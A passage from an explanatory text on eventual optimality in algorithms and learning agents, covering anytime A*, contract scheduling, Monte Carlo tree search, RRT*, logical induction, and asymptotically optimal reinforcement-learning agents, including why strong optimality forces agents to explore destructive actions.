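In practice, according to Russell and Subramanian, researchers designed a calculatively rational program, then added shortcuts and approximations until it ran fast enough. But a shortcut usually invalidates the proof that the program is calculatively rational. A chess program that looks eight moves ahead and then estimates who is winning won't return the right move in every position, however long it runs. Russell and Subramanian suspect that calculatively rational programs are poor starting points for designing programs that perform well in limited time, though they concede they haven't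 proved it.

A guarantee of eventual optimality is useful when the problem stays fixed and no one needs the answer soon. For example, an engineer with three years to choose a pipeline route can run a search that takes two years.

### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

A user can interrupt an anytime algorithm and still get an answer, except perhaps during a short period at the start. The algorithm's performance profile gives the quality of that answer as a function of when the user interrupts it.

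Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A program that runs them in this order and always keeps the best result has a quality of 0 until second 2, 0.2 until second 7, 0.5 until second 14, and 0.7 from then on. If it ran only the slowest procedure, its quality would be 0 until second 7 and 0.7 from then on. Running all three is therefore better if the program is interrupted at second 5, but worse if it is interrupted at second 10.

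If an anytime algorithm keeps the best result it has found so far, the quality of that result never falls, but it may stop improving before it reaches the optimum. Local search without restarts, for example, can stay stuck forever on a round trip that no small change improves. An anytime algorithm counts as eventually optimal only if someone has proved that the quality of its result reaches or approaches the best possible as computing time increases.

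The profile for a particular problem is also hard to know in advance. Engineers usually estimate it from test runs on typical cases, so it describes average behaviour and may be very inaccurate for that problem.

### Anytime A*

Ordinary A* returns nothing until it has found the shortest route. Hansen and Zhou (2007), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, turn it into an anytime algorithm with three changes. First, they multiply the estimate of the remaining distance by a weight greater than 1, which favours places that look close to the goal and usually produces some route much sooner. Second, the search continues after finding that route. Third, it uses the unweighted scores to discard any place that can't lead to a shorter route than the best so far.

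To show the effect, we can add one more place, Denby, to the driver's map from the A* example. Denby is 60 km by road from the start and 35 km by road from the depot, which is 32 km away in a straight line. With a weight of 2, the scores are 60 + 2 × 32 = 124 for Denby, 130 for Ashby and 146 for Barton, so the search examines Denby first.

| Place examined | Best route so far | Lowest unweighted score still waiting | Greatest possible excess |
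|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 85 (Ashby) | Unknown |
| Denby | 95 km | 85 (Ashby) | 10 km |
| Ashby | 90 km | 88 (Barton) | 2 km |
| Barton | 90 km | None | 0 km |

The last column is a proven bound. Any better route must continue from a place still waiting to be examined, so its length is at least the lowest unweighted score among those places. A driver who leaves after the search has examined Denby therefore drives at most 10 km further than necessary. From Barton, the direct road gives a route of 110 km and the road through Corley gives one of at least 92 km. The search discards both and stops because it has nothing left to examine.

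The search found the shortest route one step before it could prove that the route was the shortest. Hansen and Zhou report that this usually happens. A user who waits for the proof may spend the extra time without getting a better route.

They also prove that the search always stops and that the last route it finds is optimal. The proof assumes that a route exists, that each place has finitely many roads, and that no road is shorter than some fixed minimum. As with ordinary A*, until the search finds a shortest route, some place on such a route is waiting to be examined, with an unweighted score no higher than the route's true length L. Its weighted score is at most the weight times L. Only finitely many partial routes have scores that low, so the search must reach this place after a finite number of steps. Anytime A* is therefore also calculatively rational. It gives early answers but usually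 does more work than A*, because it examines extra places such as Denby and may return to the same place several times.

*ARA*, by Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, describes a version that gives the user more control over the bound. The search starts with a large weight ε and lowers it in steps to 1, reusing earlier results. After each round, the route is at most ε times as long as the shortest one. On a small grid with weights of 2.5, 1.5 and 1, the three rounds examined a total of 23 cells, compared with 20 for a single exact search.

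Their experiments with simulated robot arms show how useful such a bound is in practice. For an arm with six joints and more than 3 billion possible positions, the program found a movement within a factor of 3 of the optimum in about 0.05 seconds. An exact search ran out of memory, which the proofs also assume is unlimited. For an arm with 20 joints, the program's guarantee started at a factor of 30 and improved to 14.9 after 90 seconds, although the movement it had found by then may have been close to the best.

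### The doubling construction

Some algorithms need to know in advance how much time they have. A planner might choose how finely to divide the map based on its time limit, and have nothing useful to return until the time runs out. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) contrasts these "contract" algorithms with "interruptible" ones, which a user can stop without notice. Contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain.

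In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed a way to turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The machine runs the algorithm with a time limit of 1 second, then again with 2, 4, 8 and so on. When the user interrupts, it returns the answer from the longest run that has finished. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, because the time used on that run contributes nothing to the answer.

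| Current run | Ends at second | Longest finished run just before then | Time spent ÷ finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 3 | 1 second | 3 |
| 4 seconds | 7 | 2 seconds | 3.5 |
| 8 seconds | 15 | 4 seconds | 3.75 |
| 16 seconds | 31 | 8 seconds | 3.875 |

An interruption just before second 15 leaves the user with the answer from the 4-second run. With the deadline known in advance, a single run could have used all 15 seconds, which is 3.75 times as long. In general, a run of 2^k seconds ends at second 2^(k+1) − 1, and the run before it lasted 2^(k−1) seconds. The ratio for an interruption just before the end of a run is therefore 4 − 1/2^(k−1), which approaches 4 but never reaches it.

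If each run is c times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches c²/(c − 1). Doubling is the best choice because it gives the minimum, 4. Tripling gives 4.5, as does lengthening each run by half. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that no other sequence of runs on a single processor does better, even one that doesn't grow by a constant factor. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of 4. With processors running in parallel, the best possible ratio falls to about 2.6 for two and 2.1 for three, and approaches 1 as the number of processors grows.

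The factor applies to time, and its effect on quality depends on the performance profile. An algorithm that needs a budget of 5 seconds to find any route will have none to return if it is interrupted just before second 15. But if an algorithm returns the best answer with some budget B of at least a second, the doubling schedule produces that answer before time 4B, so it preserves eventual optimality and delays it by less than a factor of four.

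A schedule can do better with a forecast of the interruption. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier result that a correct forecast reduces the factor to 2, while a wrong one still leaves it no higher than 4. The designer shifts the schedule so that a run ends exactly at the forecast time. If the user is expected at second 16, an 8-second run can end at that moment. But if she arrives a hundredth of a second early, that run is lost and she gets the 4-second answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every schedule with both guarantees is equally fragile.

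The forecast can also be a probability distribution over possible times instead of a single time. If a schedule must also keep the worst-case factor of 4, the best factor it can guarantee for every such distribution is 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. For a distribution that forces this factor, the best schedule's performance declines gradually as the forecast gets worse. Giving up some of the benefit of a perfect forecast thus makes the schedule less sensitive to small errors.

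### Right in the end, with no signal

Although no program can solve the halting problem, a simple procedure eventually gets every case right. It starts with the answer "does not halt" and runs the given program one step at a time. If the program halts, the procedure permanently changes its answer to "halts". If the program runs forever, the first answer was right, but the procedure never confirms it.

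E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam studied procedures of this kind in separate papers published in 1965. In modern terms, a function f is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses g(x, 1), g(x, 2), g(x, 3), ... for each input x, and all the guesses from some point N(x) onwards equal f(x). N(x) must exist, but it doesn't have to be computable. For the halting problem, no program can compute even an upper bound on N(x) for every x, because the guess at that bound would always be correct, which would solve the problem.

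Even a tiny program can run for a long time before it halts. Turing machines are the simple abstract computers that theorists use to define computability. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape and then halts. An observer who gave up after ten million steps and concluded that it would never halt would have been wrong. Researchers have since proved that no five-state machine runs longer than this and then halts, so any that is still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever. But there is no general method for finding such limits for machines of every size.

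Random restarts also give no signal when they have found an optimal answer. This is a limitation of the method, since Held and Karp's algorithm solves the same travelling salesman problem and guarantees that its answer is optimal. For the halting problem, no method can always tell when its answer is final.

Leike and Hutter's near-optimal version of AIXI also belongs in this class. An agent approximating it would have to act on its current guess, generally without being able to tell whether more computation would change it.

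### Monte Carlo tree search

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero choose moves with Monte Carlo tree search. The program simulates many possible continuations, averages their results, and spends more simulations on the moves that look promising. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced a version called UCT. At each decision point, it tries the option with the highest value of

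X + √(2 ln p / n)

where X is the option's average reward so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and p is the number of visits to the decision point. Suppose the search has visited a point 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times with an average of 0.6, and another 20 times with an average of 0.4. The scores are about 0.94 and 1.08, so it tries the weaker-looking move next, because 20 trials say less about its true value than 80.

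Kocsis and Szepesvári present UCT as consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the true values as the number of simulations grows, and they derive bounds on the error after a finite number of simulations. They argue backwards from the end of the tree. A neglected option gets a larger bonus as p grows, so the search always returns to it eventually. At the last decisions, the averages therefore approach the true values, and the best option gets almost all the visits. The averages one level higher then approach the value of playing well from there, and so on up to the root. Devavrat Shah, Qiaomin Xie and Zhi Xu later argued that the original proof was incomplete, and proved convergence for a version with a different bonus.

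Convergence can take an extremely long time. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree that works like a corridor with a series of exits. If there are 32 exits, the first gives a reward of 31/32, the next 30/32, and so on down to 0 at the last, but walking to the very end gives the highest reward, 1. Every simulation that leaves by a later exit gets less than 31/32, so walking on looks worse than leaving by the first exit until a simulation reaches the end.

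To get there, the search must prefer walking on at all 32 exits during a single simulation, although the exit has the better average each time. Only UCT's bonus can outweigh that difference, and it grows very slowly. If the search has reached one decision point 100,000 times by then, it must have visited the point before it at least exp(100,000/2,048), or about 10^21, times. This requirement compounds at each earlier point. Coquelin and Munos conclude that the number of simulations can grow like a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the depth of the tree.

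Their proof contained an error for rewards between 0 and 1. Orseau and Munos (2024) correct it in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, and also analyse a variant of UCT with a larger bonus, which explores more. By their formula, the search needs at least 2^1024 (about 10^308) simulations to first reach the end of a 32-step corridor. Searching every branch of a binary tree of that depth would take about 4 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage.

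Orseau and Munos prove a bound of the same form for the search used in AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They assume the neural network guiding the search gives both moves equal weight, but a well-trained network might favour the right one. In a world without chance, the bound also wouldn't apply to a search that never returned to a finished line of play. Corridors like this may be rare in real games, and tree search has played Go extremely well. But the convergence theorem holds for games with and without such corridors, so a user can't tell from it which kind she has.

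Coquelin and Munos also describe a safer method that treats each complete path through the tree as a separate option. With high probability, its total loss stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, but that limit grows with the number of paths, which doubles at every level. The method avoids the problem seen in the corridor but loses much of the speed that made tree search attractive.

An algorithm can seem to converge quickly and still take too long to run. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) cites a result about AMS, a sampling algorithm that inspired Monte Carlo tree search. The error of AMS shrinks in proportion to H ln N / N, where H is the number of steps it looks ahead and N is the number of samples it draws in each situation. But its running time grows like (AN)^H, where A is the number of possible actions. With 4 actions, 10 steps and 100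 samples, that is about 10^26 operations, which would take more than 3 billion years at a billion operations per second.

### RRT* and the best path for a robot

A robot arm moves through a continuous space, so a planner can't list all its positions. The rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) picks random positions instead. For each one, it finds the nearest position already in its tree and adds a short movement from there towards the random one if nothing is in the way. In many problems, it soon finds a path to the goal. In *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2011), Sertac Karaman and Emilio Frazzoli showed that, under mild conditions, the quality of RRT's path almost surely does not converge to the optimum. RRT never revises the connections in its tree, so poor early ones remain however many positions it adds.

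Karaman and Frazzoli's algorithm, RRT*, adds two checks to RRT. When it adds a position, it looks at all the tree's positions within a certain distance and connects the new one through whichever gives the lowest-cost path from the start. It then reconnects any of those neighbours that can be reached at lower cost through the new position. They proved that the cost of the best path converges to the optimum with probability 1, while each step takes at most a constant factor more computing than in RRT.

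RRT* converges in a weaker sense than anytime A*. In most problems it gets ever closer to the optimum but never reaches it, because the shortest path around an obstacle typically has to touch the obstacle's corners, and a random sample has probability zero of landing exactly on a corner.

The theorem gives no time by which the path will be within, say, 5 per cent of the optimum. Progress is likely to be slow in high dimensions, because the typical gap between n random points in d dimensions shrinks like n^(−1/d). Halving the gap takes 4 times as many points on a flat floor, 64 times as many for an arm with six joints, and about a million times as many for an arm with 20.

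The result also depends on the distance within which the algorithm looks for neighbours. To save computation, the algorithm shrinks this distance as the tree grows. In 2020 Kiril Solovey and colleagues, including Frazzoli, reported a logical gap in the original proof. Their new proof requires the distance to shrink more slowly than Karaman and Frazzoli had specified. Engineers had by then used the original formula for nine years without a fully established guarantee, although the planner worked well in practice.

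### Logical induction

The methods so far search for an action. An agent may also need time to work out what to believe, since no program can be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and improves these probabilities over time.

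The program runs a kind of stock market. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the share's price serves as the statement's probability. Each day, a separate process adds newly proved statements to a list. The traders are programs that set their orders by simple rules, and the market includes every trader that runs reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

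About one in ten statements about distant digits of π, such as "the billionth digit is a 7", should turn out true. If the market priced them all at 5 cents, a trader could buy one share in each and make an average of 5 cents per share. Over an endless series of digits, its profit would grow without limit. In a market that no trader can exploit, the price must therefore rise towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better than chance.

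Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a market. On day n, their algorithm takes the first n traders from a list of all permitted traders and gives each a budget that limits its losses. It then searches for prices at which their combined orders can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. These amounts shrink fast enough that their total over all days is finite, so no single trader can make unlimited gains.

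The price of each statement converges, to 1 if the statement is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable, and together the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can generate an endless series of true, provable statements, the market learns the pattern, so the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if its proof will take far longer than n days to appear.

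The definition of a logical inductor doesn't constrain the price on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on a finite number of days. A market could price "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents for the first billion days and still qualify. In the π example, a trader who finds 100 mispriced digits makes about 5 dollars, which the definition allows because the gain is limited.

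The paper's algorithm may do better than the definition requires, but no program can calculate, for every statement, how long the statement's price will take to come close to its limit. With such a program, one could wait that long and use the price to tell provable statements from disprovable ones, and logicians have shown that no program can do this for every statement. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use because it finds its prices by brute-force search.

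### What a user can rely on

A guarantee of eventual optimality does not by itself help a user with a deadline. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, give the example of MYCIN, an early expert system for diagnosing infections. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to tell whether a specimen was infected, MYCIN could not make a decision before then, but a doctor often has to start treatment on early signs of bacterial growth. The laboratory caused this delay, but a program that spent the 48 hours searching would be no better for the patient.

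Without a stopping signal, someone has to choose when to take the answer. The convergence theorem doesn't help with that choice, because it holds however good or bad the current answer is. A bound on the current error, such as the one anytime A* maintains, is therefore often more useful to an operator than a proof of convergence. The operator can decide beforehand to accept any route within 10 per cent of the shortest, and keep a fallback ready in case the search doesn't reach that bound in time.

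Tests can't show whether a planner is eventually optimal either. The guarantee is about the limit, so no finite record of answers, good or bad, can prove it or rule it out. A planner that has failed every day for a year may still be eventually optimal. Test results can support an estimate of how the planner will perform next month on similar problems, but that estimate requires assumptions about the problems to come.

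Finally, the optimal answer may arrive too late to be useful. Likhachev and colleagues planned a path for an outdoor robot, taking its speed and direction into account. An exact search took 25 seconds, while their method found a path within a factor of 2.5 of the optimum in 0.6 seconds. A robot that kept moving at 1 metre per second during the exact search would be 25 metres from the start of the optimal path when the search finished.

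Restarting the computation whenever something changes doesn't solve this problem. If obstacles move every 10 seconds and an exact search takes 25 seconds, a planner that restarts each time never finishes, so the robot never receives a path. The planner is still calculatively rational for every fixed arrangement of the obstacles.

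## Eventually optimal by learning from experience

### Why more computing is not enough

When a delivery robot meets a closed door in an unfamiliar building, the door might lead to a shorter way to the lift or to stairs that would wreck the robot. Both possibilities fit everything the robot has observed, so someone has to open the door to find out which is true, because more computing can't settle it.

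An agent can have unlimited computing power, reason perfectly from its beliefs and still never discover the better option. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the first step. It spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later starting steps. Each step's reward is weighted at 90 per cent of the previous step's weight, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1.

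Trying the uncertain action once, at the start, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore at first. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will ever yield a reward has fallen to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action begins to yield a reward at step 1,000, the agent will receive 0.5 per step forever when it could have had 1.

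AIXI has the same weakness. Hutter had conjectured that it would learn to act optimally on average in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. To make an agent eventually optimal, a designer has to add exploration, which means taking actions to gain information even when the agent expects more reward from another action.

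### Strong, weak and in-mean optimality

To say that an agent's choices approach the best ones, we need a measure of how far away they are. The value of the agent's policy at step t is

Vₜ = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …] / Γₜ

Here r is the reward at each step, between 0 and 1, and γ is its discount weight. The expectation E is conditional on the history. Γₜ is the sum of all the weights from step t onwards, and dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without this division, every value would shrink to zero along with the weights, and every agent would look optimal in the limit.

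Let Vₜ be the value of the agent's policy given its history up to time t, and let V*ₜ be the highest value any policy could achieve from that history. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if the gap Δₜ = V*ₜ − Vₜ goes to zero in every environment in the class, though "goes to zero" can be defined in several ways.

| Kind of optimality | Condition | Errors that remain possible |
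|---|---|---|
| Strong | Δₜ → 0 with probability 1 | Gaps above any fixed size occur only finitely often |
| Weak | (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/n → 0 with probability 1 | Large gaps recur forever, in a shrinking share of steps |
| In mean | E[Δₜ] → 0 | Large gaps recur forever, with a shrinking probability at each step |

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean. Neither of those two implies the other, as Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) point out in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Suppose the gap is 0.1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero otherwise. Only 20 of the first million steps have a gap, and the average gap tends to zero, so the agent is weakly optimal. It isn't optimal in mean, because the expected gap at each of those steps is still 0.1.

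For the opposite case, divide time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and suppose the agent wastes the whole of block k with probability 1/k, independently of the other blocks. The chance of wasting a given step falls to zero over time, so the agent is optimal in mean. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so with probability 1 the agent wastes infinitely many blocks. Each block is about as long as all the time before it, so each wasted block pushes the average gap back up.

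### The 2011 results

Lattimore and Hutter studied the class of all deterministic computable environments, in which a program fixes the next observation and reward. They found that no computable agent is even weakly optimal for this class. The proof resembles the one that AIXI is uncomputable. It uses an environment that runs the agent's own program and rewards only actions that the program doesn't choose.

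They don't regard this as fatal. The hostile environment is about as complex as the agent, and the world is not generally designed to defeat a particular program, although a rival that learns might be. For some smaller classes of environments, a computable agent with a source of random numbers is enough.

Strong optimality fails for a different reason, which also applies to uncomputable agents. Suppose an action called "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0, with the same 90 per cent discount as before. Three downs in a row lower the agent's value by more than 0.13, so a strongly optimal agent can make such a run only finitely many times. Let T be a step after its last run. A second environment is identical until T, but from then on the third consecutive down gives a reward of 1, and so does every down that follows it. The agent sees the same rewards in both environments,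 so it behaves the same way and never makes the run that would reveal the difference. Its value in the second environment is at most 0.5, while always playing down would give 0.81.

The proof works for every computable discount, with the length of the run adjusted to the discount. A strongly optimal agent has to stop making experiments that sacrifice reward, but an environment can contain something that only such an experiment would find.

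Weak optimality allows experiments that continue forever but become rarer. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that achieves it under geometric discounting, where each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. The agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At each step t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of log t random actions. In the first million steps, it explores for only about 95. The bursts eventually become long enough to test any plan that matters under the discount.

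This process is extremely slow. With a discount factor of 0.9, only about the next 44 steps matter. If the logarithm is natural, bursts don't reach that length until about step 10^19. Even then, with two actions to choose from, a random burst matches a particular 44-step plan only about once in 18 trillion attempts.

For some discounts, even weak optimality is impossible. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent at step 1,000 gives as much weight to everything after step 2,000 as to the thousand steps in between. An environment can then offer a large reward that appears only after the agent has chosen the action "down" at every step from some step t to step 2t. To rule out such rewards, the agent would have to keep running experiments that each last as long as its whole life before them, so its average shortfall from optimal would never shrink to zero.

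### Thompson sampling

In 1933, the statistician William Thompson proposed a simpler way to explore. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. After a while it draws again. A hypothesis the agent considers 20 per cent likely therefore controls its behaviour about 20 per cent of the time.

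Leike and colleagues analyse a version for any countable class of environments, including those that involve chance. Their agent follows each hypothesis it draws for one effective horizon, a period long enough to include nearly all of the discount's weight. They prove that the agent is optimal in mean. The probability of the true environment never shrinks to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns how much reward the best policy earns. If a false hypothesis predicts a higher reward, the agent will eventually draw it, test the prediction and find it false. The theorem gives no rate, so we can't use it to tell when the gap will fall below 0.1.

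They also show that the agent isn't strongly optimal. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent can instead follow a path that gives no reward for two steps but may then give a reward of 1 if a lock has opened. In the true environment, the lock never opens. No finite history can rule out that it will open later, so the agent keeps drawing hypotheses in which it is already open, and each time it takes the first step along the path. It would do best to turn back at once, but it continues because it follows each hypothesis for a whole horizon. With a 90 per cent discount, its value at that moment is at least 0.045 below the optimum, and this shortfall keeps recurring forever.

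### Inq and the role of chance

In 2016, nobody knew whether an agent that chose its actions partly at random could be strongly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that one can. Their agent, Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), is strongly optimal in all computable environments, whether or not they involve chance, provided that the agent has a bounded horizon. A horizon is bounded if, for any ε > 0, some fixed number of upcoming steps carries all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight, however old the agent is. Geometric discounting meets this condition.

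The theorem seems to contradict the 2011 paper, whose abstract says that no agent can satisfy the strong version. The results differ because the 2011 proof assumes a deterministic agent. Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function that returns one definite action for each history, while Inq's policy returns probabilities. Neither the bounded horizon nor Inq's uncomputability explains the difference, because the 2011 proof also covers geometric discounting and uncomputable policies. Nor does Inq have an easier set of environments, since its class contains all the deterministic ones.

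In the example with up and down, suppose an agent plays down at step t with probability 1/∛t, independently each time. At step one million, it plays down with a probability of 1 per cent, and the chance of three downs in a row is one in a million. In general, that chance is about 1/t, and these chances add up to infinity, so the runs never stop and the agent will find the hidden prize. As t grows, the agent also becomes less likely to play down in the next few steps, so its gap shrinks to zero. This holds even when it has just played down twice, because the next choice is independent of the last two. The 2011 construction fails for this agent because it needs a last run of downs after which to hide the prize.

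A fixed schedule like this doesn't work in every environment. The probability of four downs in a row at around step t is about 1/t^(4/3), which has a finite sum over all steps, so the agent might never find a prize that takes four. Reducing exploration more slowly helps with longer runs, but opportunities can also become increasingly rare. If they come only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will probably miss almost all of them.

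Inq therefore explores according to how much it expects to learn. The measure is information gain, the expected change in the agent's beliefs. If two hypotheses are equally likely and an action would settle which is true, the action yields one bit. If the agent is already 99 per cent sure, the same action yields only about 0.08 bits on average. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to teach it as much as possible in m steps. It takes the next step of an expedition with probability

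min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring at or below 1. Like the agent that plays down at random, Inq decides afresh at each step whether to continue an expedition. An agent that always completed its expeditions would see its value plummet each time it began a long one.

The proof depends on Inq's initial beliefs containing a finite amount of uncertainty, so that it has only a finite amount to learn. If its chance of exploring stayed above some fixed level forever, it would gain infinite information, which is impossible. The chance of exploring therefore falls to zero. By then Inq could learn almost nothing from even the most informative expedition, so it can predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps. If its horizon is bounded, it can therefore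 choose a nearly optimal course of action. If the horizon grew over time, it might grow faster than Inq could learn, and Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

They tested a practical approximation that planned six steps ahead in small grid worlds, where the agent had to find a cell that dispensed rewards. On a 10 × 10 grid, it did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent that also seeks information. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, which moved at random whenever it drew a hypothesis that placed the dispenser beyond its planning range. The grids contained nothing dangerous. The paper lists Thompson sampling among the weakly optimal agents, although Leike and colleagues had left open whether it is one.

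### Why the guarantee is dangerous

Strong optimality is a worrying property in environments with deadly hazards. Suppose a warehouse robot passes an open loading dock every day and, after some point, never drives off the edge, either because it has never tried or because a few attempts went badly. Some computable environment is consistent with everything the robot has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the next attempt. If that environment were the real one, the robot would behave as it does now and miss the reward, so the gap between its performance and optimal performance would never close. Strong optimality covers every computable environment, so it requires the robot to keep driving off the edge.

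The 2020 paper on curiosity turns this argument into a lemma called "Try Everything". For any computable way of behaving, any number of steps and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, behave that way for that many steps from that situation infinitely often. The proof assumes that the agent isn't already on course for near-maximal rewards forever, since it would then have no reason to explore. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without this assumption.

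It follows that any event that stays within the agent's reach will eventually happen. As with random restarts, endless attempts lead to success if each has at least some fixed chance of succeeding. The event could be the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. Nearly the same result holds for weakly optimal agents when the opportunities for an event make up a lasting share of their time.

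The danger exists even over a finite future. Suppose a robot has 100 untested actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of permanent ruin. If it tries them all, its chance of surviving is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so its chance of ruin is about 63 per cent. With 500 such actions, the chance of ruin is over 99 per cent. A rule that considers one action at a time can miss this problem because the risk of any single action may look acceptable.

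An agent can be "incapacitated" in this sense without being harmed. If the owner permanently bricks up the loading dock, the robot can no longer drive off it, and the theorem holds even though the robot is unharmed. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to real incapacity. But they argue that a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose a huge amount of ability to be unable to reach any destructive state.

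The theorem also applies only to agents that can't exclude any computable environment in advance. An engineer can tell the robot that falls destroy robots and remove every hypothesis in which the loading dock leads to riches. The robot then no longer has to test the dock, but the engineer has to think of the danger beforehand, and the guarantee depends on her being right about everything she excluded.

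### Losses that the gap does not show

Asymptotic optimality would be a weak guarantee even if exploration never destroyed anything. An agent that receives no reward for its first billion steps can still be strongly asymptotically optimal, just as a logical inductor can still meet its definition if its early prices are absurd.

Leike and colleagues describe a choice among many slot machines in which the reward lost while learning is far out of proportion to the benefit. One machine reliably pays slightly less than 1, one unknown machine pays exactly 1, and the others pay nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown machines and the reliable one pays 0.999. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines on average before it finds the best. Even if it plays each only once, it gives up about 500 units of reward to gain 0.001 per step, and needs about half a million steps to recover that loss. A discounting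 agent that maximised expected reward would play the reliable machine from the start.

An agent can also meet the guarantee inside a trap, because V*ₜ is the best value that any policy could achieve from the agent's present position. Before the robot falls down the stairs, V*ₜ might be 0.9. Afterwards every policy earns 0, so V*ₜ and the robot's own value are both 0, and there is no gap between them. Cohen and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that is strongly optimal even though it destroys itself on the first step and receives no reward from then on. An agent can even satisfy the definition quickly by falling into a trap, because the best policy there is easy to find.

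Regret does record the loss. It compares the agent with the best policy from the first step onwards:

Rₘ = max E*[r₁ + … + rₘ] − E[r₁ + … + rₘ]

The first expectation is for the policy that would have earned the most over m steps, and the second is for the agent's own policy. If the robot could have earned 0.9 per step but falls down the stairs at step 10, its regret after a million steps is about 900,000. A good learner should have sublinear regret, meaning that Rₘ/m goes to zero.

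No agent can guarantee eventual optimality in every environment. Suppose a robot must go through one of two identical doors, where one leads to a fatal staircase and the other to steady rewards. Swapping what lies behind the doors gives a second environment that looks the same until the robot has chosen. Whatever its policy, the robot has at least a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed in at least one of the two environments.

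Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. If one agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one, and another follows the best policy throughout, the difference between their expected values from step t on must vanish as t grows. They prove that in such environments, under some conditions on the discount, every agent that is optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret.

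Recoverability depends on how the agent discounts future reward as well as on the absence of fatal traps. Suppose the robot can always return from a wrong turning, but needs 20 unrewarded steps to do so. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, those steps carry about 88 per cent of the total weight, however old the robot is, so the environment isn't recoverable. If the robot's horizon instead grows with age, reaching thousands of steps by its millionth step, a delay of 20 steps hardly matters.

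Much of the theory of learning agents makes a related assumption, ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from every state to every other. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption is more dangerous than an ordinary simplification. An algorithm designed for the wrong kind of measurement noise often performs only slightly worse in practice, but an agent designed as if every mistake were recoverable has no reason to avoid irreversible ones. Cohen and colleagues compare the right conditions for learning to childhood, in which parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring them is nearly safe and might lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

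### Leaving exploration to a mentor

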